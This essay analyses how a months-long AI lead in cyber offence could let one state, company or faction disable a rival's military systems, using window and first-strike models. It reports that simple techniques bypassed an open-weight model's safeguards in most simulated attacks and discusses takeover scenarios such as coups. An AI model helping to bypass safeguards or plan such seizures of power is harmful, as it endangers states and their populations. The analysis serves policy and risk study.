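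Generous and colleagues add that a gap of several months in AI capabilities could give one state a massive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already gone further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his judgement that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI takes over AI research and progress suddenly accelerates. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the advantage would be decisive even against a rival with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in TIME (*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, 2025) that AI able to automate AI research could give the first nation to have it "an expanding lead in both defensive and offensive power".

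Writers on AI call the most extreme form of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Both definitions require far more than switching off a rival's radars for a week. A first mover that could disable a rival's forces would still have to survive any retaliation, follow up the attack, and stop the rival from recovering.

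### A simple model of the window

How much time does a slow defender give a first mover? A simple model, which does not come from any published study, gives a rough answer. It needs three quantities:

- The lead (L) is the time for which only the first mover has the stronger offence.
- The hardening time (R) is how long the rival needs, once it starts, to remove or work around the flaws that matter.
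- The head start (w) is how long before the first mover gains its offence the rival starts that work.

If the first mover gains its offence on day zero, the rival's systems become safe after R − w, and the rival gains the same offence after L. The one-sided window, in which the first mover can disable the rival's systems and the rival cannot do the same, closes at whichever of these comes first:

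One-sided window = the smaller of L and (R − w), and never less than zero

The table works through three cases. The last column assumes that the first mover does not repair its own systems in the meantime.

| Lead (L) | Hardening time (R) | Head start (w) | One-sided window | Time for which both sides are then exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10 years | 1 year | 7 months | 8 years 5 months |
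| 7 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 3 years | 10 years | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |

In the first case, the rival needs another nine years to make its systems safe, but the first mover has only seven months before the rival can hit back in the same way. In the second, the rival's systems are safe after three months, and four months later it can launch the same kind of attack. If the first mover has neglected its own repairs, the rival can then attack it while being safe from the same kind of attack.

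Slow procurement therefore lengthens the window only up to the length of the lead. With a lead of seven months and a head start of one year, faster hardening shortens the window only if it brings the rival's hardening time below 19 months. Cutting that time from ten years to five would leave the window at seven months, but it would still be worth doing because it would shorten the period in which both sides are exposed from almost eight and a half years to less than three and a half.

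This weakens the most alarming comparison, between AI that improves every few months and weapons that take twelve years to deliver. When the lead is short, it hardly matters whether a replacement takes four years or twelve, since both are far too slow. Measures that take days or weeks matter much more. Suppose a navy has no head start and faces a first mover with a seven-month lead (about 30 weeks). If repairing its ships' engine controls takes ten weeks, as in the earlier quick example, the first mover has ten weeks to attack them. If the repair takes 122 weeks, as in the slow example, the first mover has the full 30. Disconnecting the controls could end that opportunity within days.

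Hardening time varies across a military's systems, and what matters is how long it takes to protect enough of them to keep fighting. An army that has fixed its office computers but not its air-defence radars may still be unable to fight, but it may be able to fight with only half of its radars working. Nobody has published a good estimate of this time for any country.

The head start can also be negative. If the first mover keeps its new offence secret and the rival starts work a year late, the hardening takes R plus a year to finish. With a seven-month lead, that delay would lengthen the window from three months to the full seven for a rival that needed only three months to harden. It would make no difference for a rival that needed ten years, because the window would already last the full seven months.

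### How long a lead might last

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how long a lead in AI lasts, because anyone can download and run them, including a state without a leading AI company. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reported that the best open-weight model for hacking, China's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two other recent open models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

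The gap in general ability appears to be shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day.

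Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview so that trusted defenders could use it first, but their lead ended. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, could also build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with the Chinese company that made GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but a US government testing centre also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber attack.

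In that case the first mover gave some defenders early access to its model, so they had a head start instead of a period in which only an attacker had it. Five months would be enough for the ten-week warship repair but far too short for the slow repair. A hostile state would presumably not share its model with the militaries it hoped to attack.

These gaps are only a rough guide to leads between states, partly because they compare models that companies have released, while a government may use one that its companies have kept private. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lead differs from the public gap when one side keeps its models private for longer than the other. If American companies keep their best models private for four months and Chinese companies for one, a public American lead of seven months is really a lead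 of ten.

Computing power also gives a state an advantage over rivals that have the same model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A state with seven times the capacity can run more copies of a model and search more enemy software at once. A rival would need longer to match that capacity than to download the model.

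Tests of hacking ability also leave out much of what an attack on a military requires, such as spies, stolen designs and hidden access to the rival's networks. A state whose model is seven months behind may already have these, while the state with the better model may have none. The open-weight gap is a reasonable estimate of how quickly published abilities spread, but a much less reliable guide to when a particular military could first disable another.

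### What the model leaves out

Access that an attacker gains during the window can last after the window closes. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, kept its access to some American infrastructure companies for at least five years. If a first mover gained access at the end of a seven-month window and kept it that long, it could threaten its rival for at least five more years. The rival would have to find the intruders as well as fix the flaws they had used to get in. It could use its own AI for this once it had caught up, and might gain access to the first mover's systems in return. The first mover could not be sure that access gained years earlier would still work when it attacked.

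AI that does AI research could make the lead more valuable without making it longer. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that once AI automates this research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. Suppose the leader reaches that point seven months before its rival and then advances three times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, the leader is 21 months of ordinary progress ahead. If the rival then speeds up in the same way, it stays seven calendar months behind, but the gap in ability is much larger than before.

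The gap in months would grow only if something else slowed the rival, such as a chip shortage or sabotage by the leader. But faster progress would still cause the defender a problem, because hardening a system against one month's model may give little protection against the next month's, so R keeps restarting. This would hurt a military that needs two years to install a patch more than one that needs ten weeks.

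The model also treats the first mover's systems as fixed, which may be its most important simplification. The first mover has the best AI for finding flaws in those systems. If it could harden its forces before its lead ended, the rival's new offence would come too late to threaten them. The one-sided window would then last until the rival had finished hardening its own forces. In the first case, that would extend the window from seven months to nine years.

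The rival's slowness could matter a great deal if the first mover hardened its own forces quickly. If both sides needed years, the first mover would lose its one-sided advantage when its lead ended and could regain it later. For example, if the first mover took five years to harden its forces, it would have the advantage for the first seven months, both sides would be exposed for nearly four and a half years, and the first mover would then have the advantage again for four years, until the rival was safe too.

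American repair records suggest that the United States would not patch its systems quickly, even with better AI to write the patches. An attacker does not need the leading model to exploit slow repair. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 for each of six versions. A state that is months behind in AI could therefore still threaten a leader that installs patches slowly, provided the attacker could obtain the patches and reach the systems. Military patches are harder to obtain than those for a public browser.

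### When a first strike would pay

A first mover may have the means to attack a rival and good reason not to use them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes a short model of a nuclear standoff that makes the decision explicit. Let V be what a successful first strike is worth to the attacker, and π the chance that it succeeds, meaning that it destroys or disables the rival's nuclear weapons before they can retaliate. The attack costs I whether or not it works. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The expected gain from striking is

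πV − (1 − π)D − I

Waiting is worth zero in this model, because both sides survive and nothing changes. The attacker therefore gains by striking only if V is larger than the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose the attack has a cost of 10 in the formula and nuclear retaliation has a cost of 1,000. These numbers are arbitrary, and only their ratio matters.

| Chance of success (π) | Calculation | Smallest gain that would justify a strike (V*) |
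|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (10 + 500) / 0.5 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | (10 + 100) / 0.9 | 122 |
| 0.99 | (10 + 10) / 0.99 | 20 |

Raising the attacker's confidence from 90 to 99 percent cuts the threshold to about a sixth, because it reduces the chance of retaliation from one in ten to one in a hundred. A slow defender could make the attacker more confident, since an exploit for software that rarely changes is likely to keep working. Slow repair might therefore make an attack more likely even if the lead, rather than the hardening time, sets the length of the window.

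A 99 percent chance of success is still very hard to reach against a large nuclear power. Even in the invented five-path example, where the attacker could probably cut each path, the chance of blocking every order was only 59 percent. The first mover would also have to deal with submarines that could receive an order weeks later and with any arrangements for firing without an order. A longer window gives the first mover more time to prepare for these, but it would still have to find the submarines.

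The formula also treats a strike as a complete success or a complete failure, though a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. And it assumes that leaders care only about average results. Most would probably refuse a one in a hundred chance of losing their country for a prize worth 21 units, even though accepting is the better choice under the formula. But no leader would know the true value of π, and advisers could persuade an overconfident one that it was higher than it really was.

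The assumption that a first mover loses nothing by waiting is the easiest to challenge. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a research institute on AI law, a country with far superior AI may be tempted to attack before its rivals catch up. If the first mover expects to lose 50 units by waiting, the gain needed to justify a strike at a 90 percent chance of success falls from 122 to 67. At 99 percent, it falls below zero, so the formula would favour a strike even if success brought no gain. Slow repair could add to this pressure, because a first mover that expects both sides to be able to disable each other for eight years has more to fear from waiting than one that expects to be safe within months.

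Tan contrasts the nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. If unsafe AGI caused a catastrophe, it would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner, so the harm drops out of the comparison between leading and following. When the winner takes everything, the threshold for deploying AGI is I / π, where π now stands for the chance that the AGI is safe. With the same cost (I) of 10 and a chance of 0.9, the threshold is about 11 units, however bad the catastrophe would be.

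If this is right, the fear of disaster may keep a state from using a lead against a nuclear-armed rival, but not from rushing to get that lead. But the result depends on second place being worth nothing and on the rival being just as likely to cause the catastrophe. The open-weight figures suggest that the loser can often catch up within months, which would make coming second much less damaging.

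### Nuclear and non-nuclear states

States without nuclear weapons are more exposed. If their worst retaliation did 20 units of damage to the attacker instead of 1,000, an attack with an even chance of success would be worthwhile for any gain above 40 units, compared with 1,020 against the nuclear power. The attacker would not need to be nearly certain of success. A window of a few weeks could be enough for a strong neighbour to blind the air defences and seize territory before the defender restored them.

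Many non-nuclear states are partly protected by nuclear-armed allies. An attacker has to guess whether the ally would risk its own cities to defend them. The ally may also depend on the victim's ports, radars or telephone lines, so a cyber attack on these could slow any help.

A nuclear-armed state can also lose a conventional war. A first mover might leave the nuclear forces alone and try to disable only the ships and aircraft near a disputed island for a month. The calculation then depends on how likely the war is to become nuclear. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 50 units even if the attack works as planned. Some governments might accept that for a large enough gain, so nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its navy. In this kind of war, the condition of ordinary radars, supply systems and radios may matter more than that of nuclear command.

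### Doubts that a lead of months would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI would be enough for domination. They number successive levels of AI ability and suggest that an actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that no single step up would give anyone such power. If rivals stay within a few months of each other, neither may ever be far enough ahead to dominate. This is reasonable, but it depends on AI improving fairly smoothly, and would be less convincing if automated research let AI improve much more in seven months than it does now.

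Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses, doubted that states could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. They argued that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which take time to build. This argument is weaker for hacking itself, because a state can copy a program without a factory. But in most known military cyber attacks, the attacker also needed bombers or soldiers to take advantage of a brief disruption, and the argument is stronger for those forces. A first mover that could not reach its rival's territory would gain little from switching off the rival's radars.

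Theft could shorten the first mover's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework that ranks the security of AI companies on five levels, with the highest able to keep out the top-priority operations of well-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put the companies at level two or three. A rival that steals the model can catch up almost at once if it has the computers and skilled staff to run it. The theft might cut a seven-month lead to one month. For a military that needs years to harden its systems, stealing the attacker's model may be the quickest way to end the attacker's one-sided advantage, though it would not make those systems any safer.

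*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports another objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart AI-enabled attempts to find submarines or stop missiles, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Patell and Guest similarly think it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, because many difficult technical conditions would have to be met at once.

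The sceptics make a good case that a few months' lead in today's AI would not let one great power dominate another. Such dominance is harder to rule out with future AI, which might improve itself as no earlier technology has. The claims of Aschenbrenner and of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang depend on that possibility, but not on slow procurement. If AI soon became as powerful as they expect, a military that could repair everything within a year might be almost as helpless as one that needed ten years.

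### A lagging rival's reasons to strike early

A state that expects to fall behind may act before the first mover has a chance to disable it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that rivals of a nation close to superintelligent AI might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider missile strikes on data centres possible. Generous and colleagues raise the same danger and note that no one knows where states' red lines would be.

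Slow defence could strengthen this incentive. A military that can harden its systems in nine months has a useful response when it sees a rival pulling ahead, but one that needs ten years cannot finish in time. The slower military is left with copying or stealing the technology, threatening retaliation, relying on crude measures such as disconnecting its systems, or attacking the rival's AI programme. An attack will look less foolish to its leaders if they believe the other options will fail.

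Specialists disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive war most likely, and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette among those who consider it least likely. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyber attacks may fail to stop a rival's programme. The United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if they saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

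The lagging state acts on what it believes about its rival, and that belief may be wrong. It might attack to prevent a decisive advantage that its rival would never have gained. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because a state that cannot see a rival's private models may assume the worst.

Patell and Guest suggest that the leading state could lower the risk by credibly committing not to threaten its rivals' survival. Such promises are hard to believe because a state's intentions may change when it becomes much stronger. A short lead makes them easier to believe, since a rival that expects to catch up in seven months needs the promise to hold for only that long. But both sides would still be dangerously exposed afterwards, because the promise would not fix the weaknesses in their computers.

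### A company or a domestic faction as first mover

The first mover could be a company rather than a government. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They expect the distinction to matter less than it seems, because the government could buy the most important capabilities or work more closely with the companies. Foreign rivals may not see a distinction. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman ability at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked its success to the power of the American state.

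The window model would still apply if a company turned its AI against its own government. The company's lead would be the time before the government or another company obtained a comparable model, and the government would take as long to harden its systems as it would against a foreign attacker. The company might have better access than a foreign attacker, because some AI models already run on military networks.

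A company would find it much harder to follow up the attack. It has no army, and its offices, staff and data centres are usually within reach of the police, who could still make arrests or cut off its electricity while air defences were down. The company could do great damage or demand concessions, but disabling radars would not enable it to govern a country. It would need allies within the state, or AI-controlled weapons of its own, to turn a temporary advantage into lasting power.

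A faction inside the armed forces or the government may already have some of what a company lacks, such as accounts, passwords and troops who follow its orders. Nuclear retaliation would hardly deter it, because a government is very unlikely to fire nuclear weapons at its own capital. This makes D small in the threshold formula, so a plot might look worthwhile to the faction even with a modest chance of success.

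The faction's main difficulty would be getting its orders obeyed. Cutting the government's communications could also cut off the plotters' supporters, and soldiers might refuse a strange order sent over a network they knew to be compromised. The same problem could affect a country that had won a race abroad, and Amadori and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether such a winner would stay stable at home.

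In a coup, a few days without working government communications might be enough for the plotters to take power, because they do not have to cross an ocean or find submarines. Whether the government needs one year or ten to patch its networks would then make little difference. It would matter more whether loyal commanders could reach each other by telephone, radio or messenger on the first night.
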